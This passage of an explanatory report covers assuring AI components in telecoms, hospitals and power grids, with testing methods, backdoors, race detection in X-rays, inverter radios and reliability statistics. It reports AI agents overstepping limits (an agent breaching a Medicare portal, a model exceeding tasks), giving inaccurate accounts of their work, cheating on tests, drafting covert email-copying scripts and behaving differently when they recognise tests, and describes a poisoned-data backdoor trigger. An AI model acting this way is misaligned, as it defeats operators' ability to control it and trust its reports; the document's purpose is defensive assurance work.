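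Agents have also left their scope on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the agent as an internal one without the typical safeguards of public models, so this was not ordinary deployment either. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

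OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs, but did not notify the Australian agency until 10 September. The government's systems had not detected it, and investigators are to examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). An operator should therefore not rely on the vendor, or on the owner of the system an agent has breached, to report promptly that the agent has exceeded its scope.

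Later in September, OpenAI shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was hard to balance that persistence against staying within scope, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The case shows that tests before release can catch this problem, and that a newer model can be worse at staying within scope than the one it was meant to replace.

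### Whether narrow tools are safer

Most operators will never give an agent a hacking challenge and an open internet connection. A scribe that receives a recording and returns a draft can't break into a government portal, because no other software runs its text as commands. Its important errors are omissions and inventions, which doctors have to catch. AISI reports no clear sign so far of similar trouble outside testing, and US banks, which use agents widely, had not suffered such an incident by November, according to Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026).

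The 2026 incidents are therefore a poor guide to tools with very few permissions. But a tool with a narrow purpose may still have broad permissions. The agent in the Medicare case had a harmless research task, and AISI did not expect its agents to use their internet access against real people. Even if the phone company let its agent only edit fault tickets, the agent could still leave a customer without service if closing a ticket automatically cancelled an engineer's visit.

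An operator can find out how narrow a tool is by listing every action its permissions allow and what other software does in response. Several of the banks are now restricting how long their internal agents can run and which credentials and systems they can use. One source told Reuters that institutions also need to record which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved it.

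### How to test an agent

The agent's permissions are the easiest part to test because the test doesn't need the model. An engineer logs in with the agent's account and sends the forbidden commands directly. If the gateway carries out one of them, such as restarting a cabinet that serves 600 customers, that limit exists only in the prompt. The engineer should also try any other route to the same equipment.

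The company should test the agent itself on a copy of the real systems with invented records, where a mistake can't hurt anyone. It should run each task several times, because a single run can't show whether the agent fails only on certain tasks. Suppose the agent succeeds in 90% of runs. It may always complete 90 tasks out of 100 and always fail the other ten, in which case the company can assign those ten to a person. Or it may have a 10% chance of failing on every run of every task, in which case the company can't pick out tasks to reassign, and only about 35% of tasks will pass ten runs in a row. The company should also reword some requests without changing their meaning and check that the agent takes the same action.

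Many of the tasks should give the agent a reason to go beyond its scope. In some, a customer asks for another person's records or the complaint contains text that reads like an instruction. Others should be impossible with the agent's permissions, because AISI believes that near-impossible tasks make rule-breaking more likely. In those, the agent should stop and report the obstacle. The company also needs ordinary tasks that the agent should complete, since an agent that refuses everything would pass the other tests.

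Testers then have to check what the agent did, because its own report may be wrong, as some of GPT-6.1 Astra's were. They can compare the database before and after each run and read the command log. If the agent reports that it booked an engineer, the booking should exist, and nothing else should have changed. AISI also reviews transcripts of its capability tests by hand, in case a model scored well by breaking the rules. All five models in one of its studies tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

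The company should repeat all of this whenever the model, the prompt or the permissions change, and ask the vendor for a fixed version and advance notice of updates. Even a safety improvement can have side effects. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing emails secretly to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects the cause was training meant to help models resist prompt injection, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The company should also compare the old and new versions task by task, because both could pass 190 of 200 tasks but fail a different ten.

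## Functions that nobody specified, and how to look for them

A company tests an agent against a list of things the agent should do and things it might wrongly do. The sixth claim, that a component has no other function, also covers functions nobody thought to list.

### Where unspecified functions come from

A model can learn an extra function as a by-product of its training. The hypothetical bleed detector was trained to match radiologists' labels. If bleeding is more common in older patients, the detector may have learned to tell old brains from young ones, although nobody specified that it should estimate age.

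A general-purpose model also has abilities the buyer does not need. A hospital may buy an AI scribe only to draft notes, but the language model inside it can probably write computer code and recommend a drug dose.

Sometimes an unspecified function is an ordinary feature that the vendor left out of the documentation. For example, a manufacturer may put the same circuit board in several products and document only the features it switched on in each.

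Finally, an attacker can plant a function, which security engineers call a *backdoor*. For example, an attacker could add scans with a small white square in one corner to the bleed detector's training data and label them all as clear, including those that show bleeding. The model would learn to report no bleeding whenever the square appears, but it would process every other scan normally.

An ordinary *acceptance test*, which checks that the required functions work before the buyer takes over a product, will miss all of these. The hospital might run 5,000 scans with known diagnoses and measure sensitivity and specificity. None of the scans has a white square, so a model with the backdoor does as well as one without it. The test compares scores with diagnoses, so it does not show whether the model can also estimate age. Nobody testing a scribe's notes asks the scribe for code, and a hidden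 radio does not change how much power an inverter produces.

More tests of the same kind would not help much. For example, a particular six-letter string might trigger a backdoor in a phone company's agent. There are about 309 million such strings, and trying one every second would take almost ten years.

### Models that detect race in medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. Radiologists generally believe this is almost impossible. The researchers do not report testing radiologists directly against the models, so the comparison rests on that belief.

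They used about 680,000 chest X-rays from three collections: MIMIC-CXR (53,073 patients), CheXpert (65,400) and one from Emory University in Atlanta (90,518). They tested each model on held-back images from the collection it was trained on, then on the other two collections. They also trained models on smaller sets of other images. The table gives the AUROC for identifying Black patients.

| Images | Same collection as training | Other collections |
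|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | Not reported |
| Neck X-rays | 0.91 or 0.92 | Not reported |
| Hand X-rays | 0.87 or 0.91 | Not reported |

Where the table has "or", the paper gives two different figures for what appears to be the same test. The hand X-rays came from only 691 patients, so that result is the least certain.

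The chest X-ray models worked almost as well on images from other hospitals, so a local clue, such as a letter that one hospital's technicians put on every image, cannot easily explain these results. The researchers then tried to predict race from other possible clues without using the images. Body mass index gave an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance. Recorded diseases gave at most 0.61, and so did breast density combined with age. A model combining age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65.

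Bone density did not explain the results either. When the researchers removed the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone appears, the AUROC was still about 0.95, though they acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible.

Disease may explain some of the models' ability to identify race, because a model trained on X-rays with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUROC of only 0.75. But balancing a dataset often means discarding images, so a smaller training set may account for part of the drop. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, the AUROC for identifying Black patients was about 0.95.

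The researchers also tried to find where in the image the information was. With only a ninth of the image, the models usually performed almost as well as with the whole. After one filter removed everything except fine detail, the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray, but the models still performed well. The researchers never identified the features the models relied on.

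Race is easier to detect in some kinds of medical data than in others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) tested models on echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart. The models predicted age and sex accurately at different institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well to new institutions. They seemed to infer race from other characteristics that differ between groups. An earlier study of 1,296 patients' chest X-rays, which Gichoya and colleagues discuss, found an AUROC of only 0.66 for race. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

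### Whether diagnostic models use this information

A model that can detect race may treat patients differently even if its developer never gives it their race. Suppose a certain shadow on an X-ray always means disease, and the hospital that supplied the training data had two groups of patients, A and B, of equal size. Doctors there recorded the disease in 95% of group A patients with the shadow, but in only 80% of those in group B because they had fewer follow-up tests.

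A model that cannot distinguish the groups learns to give patients with the shadow a score of about 0.88. A model that can distinguish them matches the labels better by giving those in group A 0.95 and those in group B 0.80. With a threshold of 0.85, the first model flags everyone with the shadow and the second flags only those in group A. The second model would look better calibrated against the hospital's own records, because its scores match the recorded rate in each group.

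Gichoya and colleagues trained models to predict race, and their results show that the images contain this information and that a network can learn to extract it. They did not show that diagnostic models use it when they make a diagnosis. They cite other research in which chest X-ray models were more likely to miss disease in Black patients, and they conclude that models "appear to make use of this capability". That is plausible, but differences in label or image quality could also cause such a gap. The studies of echocardiograms and vital signs do not settle the question, because they too examined how well models predict race and not how diagnostic models use it.

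To investigate a particular diagnostic model, engineers can examine its *internal representations*, the numbers it calculates on the way from image to score. They collect these numbers, h, for many patients and train a small separate model, called a *probe*, to predict race from them:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w and b are numbers that the probe learns. If the probe succeeds, the internal numbers contain information about race. But an untrained network may pass some of that information through from the image as well, so engineers should run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

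A successful probe does not show that the diagnosis depends on race. To test that, engineers can remove the direction that the probe found:

h′ = h − (h·u)u, where u = w/‖w‖.

They then let the model finish its calculation with h′ instead of h. If one group's scores change much more than the other's, the model was probably using something along that direction. It may not have been race itself, because other features, such as bone density, can lie partly in the same direction.

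A probe that finds nothing proves only that this kind of probe could not extract the information from these patients' data. For example, a network could encode race in whether two of its internal numbers have the same sign. The simple probe above cannot detect that pattern, but later steps in the network could still use it.

Probing also requires access to the model's internals, which hospitals often do not have. A hospital can instead take patients with a confirmed diagnosis and compare the model's sensitivity across racial groups. If the results are similar, the model worked about equally well for each group in that sample, whether or not it can detect race. Gichoya and colleagues recommend such audits by race, sex and age, and ask that image collections include patients' self-reported race, which the comparison requires.

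### Undocumented radios in solar inverters

A dispute about solar inverters that began in 2025 left important questions unanswered, even though undocumented features should be easier to find in physical equipment, which engineers can open.

In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters. The Watch, a journal for military and security professionals, reprinted the story. The story's two unnamed sources said the devices could let someone bypass a utility's firewall and switch off inverters remotely. One source said experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. The sources did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found.

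In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier criticized the article's lack of detail, calling the piece "short on fact and long on innuendo". Garikoitz Sarriegi of the solar consultancy Kiwa PI Berlin also urged caution, according to ESS News' *Industry insiders call for more details about Reuters report* (2025). He said Spanish manufacturers can also shut down their inverters remotely, with the client's permission, and expected other European manufacturers to say the same.

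The US Department of Energy later examined about 30 inverters and found two whose communications differed from their official documents. It judged the differences neither malicious nor intentional, and found "no definitive evidence" that anyone had deliberately added malicious wireless functions to the inverters. Nichola Groom of Reuters reported in February 2026 that the department had shared its analysis with some energy companies but had not published it.

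The analysis confirms that documents can be wrong about what an inverter contains, but it neither supports nor rules out the more alarming claim that someone installed the devices for sabotage. A sample of thirty is small, and press accounts do not say whether it included the equipment that Reuters' sources had described.

pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) notes that a Danish trade group ruled out a link between suspicious components reported in Denmark and the American reports, and said the components were not specific to the solar sector.

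The manufacturers have said little. Reuters did not name any of them as the source of the devices, so no company had a specific accusation to answer. Huawei, the largest supplier of inverters, declined to comment. Before the 2025 reports, it had said that its inverters met all cybersecurity requirements, according to PV Tech's *Huawei*.

In July 2026 the US FCC nevertheless banned new models of inverters made in any foreign country (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *US government bans foreign-produced inverters*). The Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, according to Reuters. In August the FCC exempted some inverters eligible for a US manufacturing tax credit and extended the ban to wired models (Touriño Jacobo, *FCC removes eligible 45X inverters from foreign ban, includes wired ones*).

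The ban does not cover installed inverters or models the FCC had already approved. It is also based on where equipment was made, not what it can do, so operators still have to find out what their inverters contain.

The possible damage depends on how many inverters one attacker could control. The Department of Energy considered a single compromised inverter unlikely to affect a whole grid. Experts told Reuters that control of 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption in Europe, while an expert quoted by the German broadcaster DW put the figure at about 10 gigawatts. DW also reported in 2026 that nobody was known to have used Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

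### Inventories and vendor disclosure

Operators cannot test AI components they don't know they have. CISA and its partners recommend an inventory of every AI component in operational technology and of the other components that depend on each one. Purchased equipment makes the inventory harder to compile, because some industrial devices now have built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. A useful entry would record the model's version, inputs and network connections, and what the model can change.

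An inventory that lists no AI in a device proves only that nobody declared or noticed any. The entry can also go out of date. According to Sarriegi, manufacturers often update an inverter's internal software remotely after certification, and the updates do not necessarily need to be certified.

Most of the information for an inventory has to come from vendors. CISA and its partners advise operators to require disclosure in contracts and ask for a *software bill of materials*, a list of the software components in a product. They also suggest that vendors tell customers when they find signs that an AI component can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

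An operator can hold a vendor to a statement that there are no other functions, but the statement reflects only what the vendor knows and is willing to put in writing. The Department of Energy found that inverter documents often list only the communication features that are switched on. A vendor may also not know what its model has learned. A bill of materials can list the bleed detector's weights as a file, but it would not show that the model can estimate age.

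A vendor can also supply a *checksum*, a short code calculated from a file, so that the operator can confirm it received the model the vendor tested. A matching checksum is good evidence that nobody altered the file on the way, but it would not reveal a backdoor already in the model when the vendor tested it.

### Teardown and traffic inspection

In a *teardown*, engineers open a device, identify its chips and antennas, and compare them with the documents. They can also analyse its *firmware*, the software stored in the device, to look for features that are present but switched off. The Department of Energy recommends detailed firmware analysis for inverters.

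A teardown that finds nothing unexpected shows only that the engineers found no undocumented part in that unit. The manufacturer may use different parts in the next batch. *No se encuentran pruebas definitivas de dispositivos ocultos en los inversores solares*, a summary on the Spanish news aggregator Menéame, reports that Kiwa PI Berlin examined one installed inverter from a major Chinese manufacturer and found that it could communicate only through wired connections. That finding is reassuring about one model but is little evidence about the rest of the market.

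*Traffic inspection* records what a device sends and receives in use. Suppose the bleed detector secretly sends every scan to an outside server. At 500 scans a week and 100 megabytes each, a network engineer would easily notice the 50 gigabytes of weekly traffic. A short message once a month would be much harder to find. Encryption usually hides the content of messages, but the engineer can still see where they go and how large they are.

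A clean traffic record proves that the device sent nothing unexpected over the monitored connections during that period. An engineer who monitors only the network cable would miss a cellular radio, so inverters also need a check for wireless signals. Neither method is much use for finding a learned ability. The bleed detector, for example, can estimate age without any extra chip or message.

### Testing for other abilities

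To look for learned abilities, testers have to give a model inputs outside its normal job. They might give the bleed detector a child's scan or a knee scan and see whether it still returns a score. They might ask the phone company's agent to write code, give medical advice or describe another customer's account. Testers can't try every such request, so they should start with abilities that could do serious harm given the agent's permissions.

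If the agent fails every request tested, the result covers only those requests as worded. A model may fail a task under one prompt and succeed under another. *Capability elicitation* is an attempt to find a model's best possible performance by improving the prompt, supplying tools or training the model further.

For example, the phone company wants to know whether its agent could write commands that reconfigure a router. With the normal prompt, the agent fails in all 20 attempts. Testers then give it the router's manual, some worked examples and a chance to correct its errors, and it succeeds in 12 of 20. From the first test alone, the company would have concluded that the agent lacked this ability.

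Further training can reveal more, but it can also create new abilities. If the model learns to write router commands from 50 examples when a basic model needs 50,000, it probably already had most of the necessary knowledge.

A negative result from elicitation is stronger evidence than one from an ordinary test, but it proves only that the testers could not produce the ability with the time and methods they had. An attacker may find a better prompt. A positive result shows what the model can do with help, but not how often it will do it in normal use.

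### Models that recognise tests

All of these tests rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as in real use. Some language models can apparently tell the difference. Testers have seen models comment in their written reasoning that a task looks like a test, and AISI cautioned that GPT-6 Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. Invented customer names or an unusually tidy database could reveal to a model that it is being tested.

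If a developer's training mostly rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests, the model may learn to behave well mainly in such situations, even without a plan to deceive. Conventional software can do something similar by design. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions when they detected a laboratory test.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent has a certain harmful habit. Its tests would reveal the habit 90% of the time if the agent behaved normally. After a clean result, the chance that the agent has the habit is

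(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

Now suppose that an agent with the habit has a 60% chance of recognising the tests, and always behaves well when it does. The chance that it passes is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, and a clean result leaves

(0.1 × 0.64) / (0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9) ≈ 6.6%.

The clean result has reduced the risk by about a third instead of almost nine-tenths. If the agent always recognised the tests, the result would not be evidence about the habit, and the risk would stay at 10%. The real chance that the agent recognises a test is hard to measure, because a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them in its reasoning.

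Companies can make an agent less likely to recognise a test by building tests from real work, such as old fault reports with the customers' names replaced. They can also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its logs from live use. A difference would be a warning sign, but a match would not rule out a rare behaviour, which may not appear even in a large number of runs.

The problem is smaller for the bleed detector, which gives a scan the same score in testing and in live use if the software and settings are the same. It can still respond to features that differ between test scans and live ones, such as the white square in the backdoor example.

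### Removing functions and limiting permissions

An operator can also remove functions it does not need, without first learning whether they are dangerous. The Department of Energy advises inverter owners to check which communication methods their devices support and disable the unnecessary ones. CISA and its partners recommend contracts that let the operator switch AI features on or off.

After disabling a function, engineers should try to use it. A failed attempt shows only that the function was unavailable by that route at that time. A vendor's update could switch a disabled radio back on, so physically removing the radio, if the warranty and safety rules allow it, gives stronger protection.

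Learned abilities are much harder to remove than features like a scribe's web search, which a hospital can simply disable. A hospital cannot delete the part of an X-ray model that detects race. Gichoya and colleagues found that blurring the images, adding noise or hiding parts of them did not fully remove the information about race. They doubt that developers can make such models "colorblind", so they recommend designing and testing for equal results across groups instead.

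*Minimal permissions* means giving a component access only to what its task requires. CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of an industrial network to the AI instead of giving the AI lasting access to that network. A maintenance model that receives copies of sensor readings can still produce a wrong forecast, but it has no connection it could use to open a breaker.

Permissions can limit the harm even from abilities that nobody has discovered. If the system refuses a forbidden command, that proves only that the account could not carry out that command by that route. There could still be another route, such as a hidden cellular radio.

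Restricting permissions also doesn't prevent harm caused by the permitted output. The bleed detector needs permission to reorder the radiologist's list, and if it gives lower scores to one racial group, those patients wait longer.

### Whether operators look for unspecified functions

No hospital, power company or telecom operator appears to have published a routine programme to test AI components for unanticipated capabilities, though some may do it privately. The American Hospital Association survey reports how many hospitals check their models for accuracy and bias and monitor them after launch. A bias check might reveal that a model treats racial groups differently, but a hospital could complete all these checks without looking for other unanticipated capabilities.

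CISA and its partners recommend regular *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Their guidance is voluntary and does not show how many operators follow it. Government laboratories and outside specialists did most of the documented searches for undocumented features in inverters, and those searches concerned communication equipment, not AI.

Operators that want to look for unspecified functions may also need the vendor's help. According to Sarriegi, several large Spanish engineering firms say they cannot change an inverter's settings or firmware without the manufacturer's permission. He said manufacturers had occasionally refused access or taken a long time to grant it.

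## How much a failure-free test can prove

Suppose the phone company's agent completes 100 test tasks without a forbidden restart. It could still make one later, but the company can calculate how often that might happen. The same calculation applies to any test based on sampling, such as a hospital's silent trial or a grid operator's replay of old storms.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that one trial fails. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound, we look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

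(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The agent's 100 clean tasks are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. With 20,000 fault reports a month, that could mean 600 forbidden restarts. To show an average of no more than one a month, the company would need 60,000 clean tasks.

For the bleed detector, 10,000 scans without a miss support an upper bound of 3 misses per 10,000 scans. However, the detector can only miss a bleed on a scan that shows one. If 1% of the scans show bleeding, the test included only 100 chances to miss a bleed, and the detector could still be missing 3% of them in use.

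Engineers often state the reliability of a protection system per *demand*, meaning an occasion on which it has to act. Showing that a system's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 failure-free trials for 95% confidence, or 46,000 for 99%. According to Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, 1 in 10,000 was the target for a hardwired backup system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. The main system, which relied on software, had a target of 1 in 1,000.

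Some requirements are far stricter. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite a limit for airliners of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, though at the time this limit excluded software faults. Such a strict limit is understandable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. But showing by testing that a system meets the limit would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one unit.

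### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for automatic protection systems, sorts safety functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs) by how rarely they fail dangerously. It has one scale for functions that act on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions that run continuously. The table shows how much failure-free testing would support the least strict failure rate in each level's range with 95% confidence.

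| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean running time on one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 3,400 years |
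| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 34,000 years |

To earn its level, a function must meet the standard's design requirements as well as pass testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of the standard highly recommends statistical testing of software at SIL 4, while another part states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

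The bleed detector in Geneva missed about one bleed in six. If each bleed counted as a demand, the detector would fall short of SIL 1. It does not need a SIL rating as an aid to radiologists, but a hospital that wanted to remove the radiologist would be starting from that miss rate.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways around these numbers. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission. A unit that just met this target would run for more than a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 units on test, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

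Engineers can try to save time by fixing each bug they find and projecting how the failure rate will fall. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take hundreds of thousands of years.

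Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But to confirm independence, engineers would have to observe joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

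Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every version. Suppose a hospital runs two bleed detectors that each miss 10% of bleeds. If a fifth of the bleeds are thin, and each detector misses 42% of the thin ones and 2% of the others, both detectors will miss the same bleed in about 3.6% of cases, even if their misses are independent within each group. The figure would be 1% if all bleeds were equally hard to detect.

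Some products are very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers learned this from the records of many switches in use, and a buyer of a new product has no such records.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely but run quickly in tests. If a system acts once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. Many AI components work this way. At that speed, the bleed detector could process 30,000 stored scans in under an hour. But someone still has to check the answers, and a radiologist who spent five minutes on each scan would need 2,500 hours.

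### Combining tests with other evidence

Engineers usually know something about a product before they test it, such as how its makers designed it or how earlier versions behaved. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a *prior*, which assigns probabilities to possible failure rates, and then update those probabilities with the test results.

Without such knowledge, a failure-free test proves little. Littlewood and Strigini show that after t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of running another t hours without one is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. A vendor's record helps a little. If all n of its earlier products met their requirements, a similar formula, (n + 1) / (n + 2), gives the probability that the next one will too. For ten products, that is about 92%.

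A complete prior contains many beliefs that nobody has evidence for. *Conservative Bayesian inference* lets the assessor state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then finds the worst result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give. Researchers have applied it to self-driving vehicles and to classifiers, which include the bleed detector, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022).

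Suppose an assessor has read the short gateway program that blocks forbidden restarts and is 90% confident that it has no faults. The assessor assumes nothing about how often a faulty version would fail. If the program then handles 1,000 demands correctly, the probability that it will handle the next 1,000 is at least the minimum, over all values of u, of

(0.9 + 0.1u²) / (0.9 + 0.1u),

where u is the chance that a faulty version passes 1,000 demands. The minimum is about 97%, compared with 50% for an assessor who knew nothing beforehand. It occurs when u is about 0.49, because the worst fault is rare enough to have a fair chance of passing the test but common enough to cause trouble later.

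This argument helps much less with a learned model. Nobody could justify 90% confidence that the bleed detector is faultless, and a single failure would prove that it isn't. The guarantee would then fall to zero, because the assessor has set no limit on how often a faulty version could fail. The prior would be more useful if the assessor also gave evidence that the failure rate is very probably below some figure.

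Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how much extra testing this caution requires. An assessor who starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure for a 99% chance that the next 46 will succeed. An assessor who commits only to rough ranges consistent with that prior needs about 39,000 to 47,000 for the same assurance. If one demand fails, the first assessor needs 9,229 in total and the second needs between 52,000 and 63,000. These higher totals assume that fixing the fault has not made the software more reliable, which is more cautious than restarting the count.

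Prior evidence can therefore replace some testing, but only as far as someone can justify that evidence. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that demonstrating extremely high reliability is often infeasible and that their method needs priors that strongly influence the result.

### What the calculation assumes

The 3/n rule applies only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose one scan in 20,000 shows a metal clip, and the detector always fails on such scans. A test of 10,000 scans has a 61% chance of including none. The bound of 3 failures in 10,000 would then be correct as an average, but the detector would still fail on every scan with a clip. Attackers cause a worse problem because they do not choose inputs at random. Even if the agent handles 10,000 ordinary complaints correctly, we cannot infer any limit on how often it will fail on complaints written to mislead it.

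The trials also have to be independent. A dispatch model that makes one decision a minute makes 10,080 in a week, but if the weather was mild throughout, they are closer to one trial than to 10,080. Salako and Zhao use a formula for the chance that a system passes n tests when one failure makes another more likely:

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹,

where x is the overall failure probability and λ is the probability that a failure follows a failure. If x is 1 in 10,000 and the trials are independent, the system has a 5% chance of passing 30,000 tests. If failures come in runs that average 100, so that λ is 0.99, the chance is 97%.

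In Salako and Zhao's examples, an assessor who thinks such clustering is only 5% likely at first becomes more confident as clean results accumulate. In the worst case, that confidence then falls towards zero, because an extremely long clean run starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that nobody is noticing the failures.

A vendor that supplies one model to many sites can easily overstate the number of independent trials. Suppose its model handles 300 scans from each of 100 hospitals without failure, and the vendor claims 30,000 trials. If the model fails only with certain scanner settings, and each hospital uses one setting, the vendor has run only 100 independent trials. The problem could still affect 3% of hospitals.

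Sharing a model also exposes many sites to the same rare fault. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running. A single hospital would probably never encounter such a fault, but 10,000 installations together would encounter it about twice a year. If a particular date triggered it, all the installations could fail on the same day.

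The rule also assumes that the model stays the same. After an update, the old trials are evidence about a different model. A hospital that takes 500 scans a week and gets an update every four weeks sees about 20 bleeds between updates, so even if the model catches all of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix could reduce reliability. Running stored scans through each new version rebuilds the evidence with fairly little effort, as long as the vendor did not train on them.

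Finally, the 3/n bound on the failure rate assumes that staff notice every failure. If they notice only one in ten, the chance of a clean record is (1 − 0.1p)ⁿ and the bound rises to 30/n. If nobody checks the unflagged scans, a clean record puts no limit on how often the AI misses something.

### Which claims sampling can support

Sampling works well for measuring ordinary performance and modest failure rates. A few hundred local cases can show whether a sepsis model catches 60% of cases or 40%, and 3,000 tasks without a violation can show that an agent breaks a rule in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 tasks of that kind. Sampling can therefore support the site performance claim. It can also support the stability claim if the operator keeps collecting cases, although a small hospital may need months to detect a decline.

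A failure-free test cannot establish the limits claim, which concerns inputs that no test included. Formal verification can cover those inputs for some small networks. For other models, the operator has to refuse unfamiliar inputs or block dangerous outputs. Restricting permissions is the equivalent safeguard for the no-other-function claim, because a failure-free test cannot rule out a function with a rare trigger. The test supports the combination claim only for the combinations and conditions it included. The target claim needs a different kind of evidence, because a model that predicts the wrong outcome can pass every trial.

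Where a failure would be intolerable, Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the wider system so that it doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. They cite UK nuclear guidance under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further protection.

A grid operator can do the same with a dispatch model. Suppose 3,000 failure-free trials show that the model proposes a plan with an overload in fewer than 1 in 1,000 decisions. Another 3,000, using deliberately overloaded plans, show that a power-flow check misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 overloads. If the two fail independently, an overload gets through less than once in a million decisions. Showing that rate directly would take three million trials. But if both rely on the same faulty meter, the rate could be close to 1 in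 1,000. The operator also needs a *fallback*, a simpler automatic or manual mode that takes over when the check rejects the model's plan.

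## Monitoring, fallback and human oversight during operation

A system can be safe even if nobody has fully verified its AI component, as long as something else stops the component's errors before they do harm. Hospitals already rely on this with some infusion pumps. After major surgery, a patient can press a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify beforehand what a person in severe pain will do, but the pump can refuse a dose requested too soon after the last one. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* uses the pump as an example of a system that has to be safe whatever one part of it does.

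### The Simplex arrangement

Sha and other engineers developed a general version of this idea, called *Simplex*, for equipment under computer control. It has four parts:

1. An *advanced controller* does the job well, but nobody has proved that it is safe. This can be the AI component.
2. A *simple controller* does the job less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the equipment safe if it takes over in time.
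3. A *monitor* tracks the state of the equipment and knows the region from which the simple controller can still recover.
4. A *switching rule* hands control to the simple controller before the equipment leaves that region.

The region is smaller than the set of acceptable states because it excludes those from which failure can no longer be avoided. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash.

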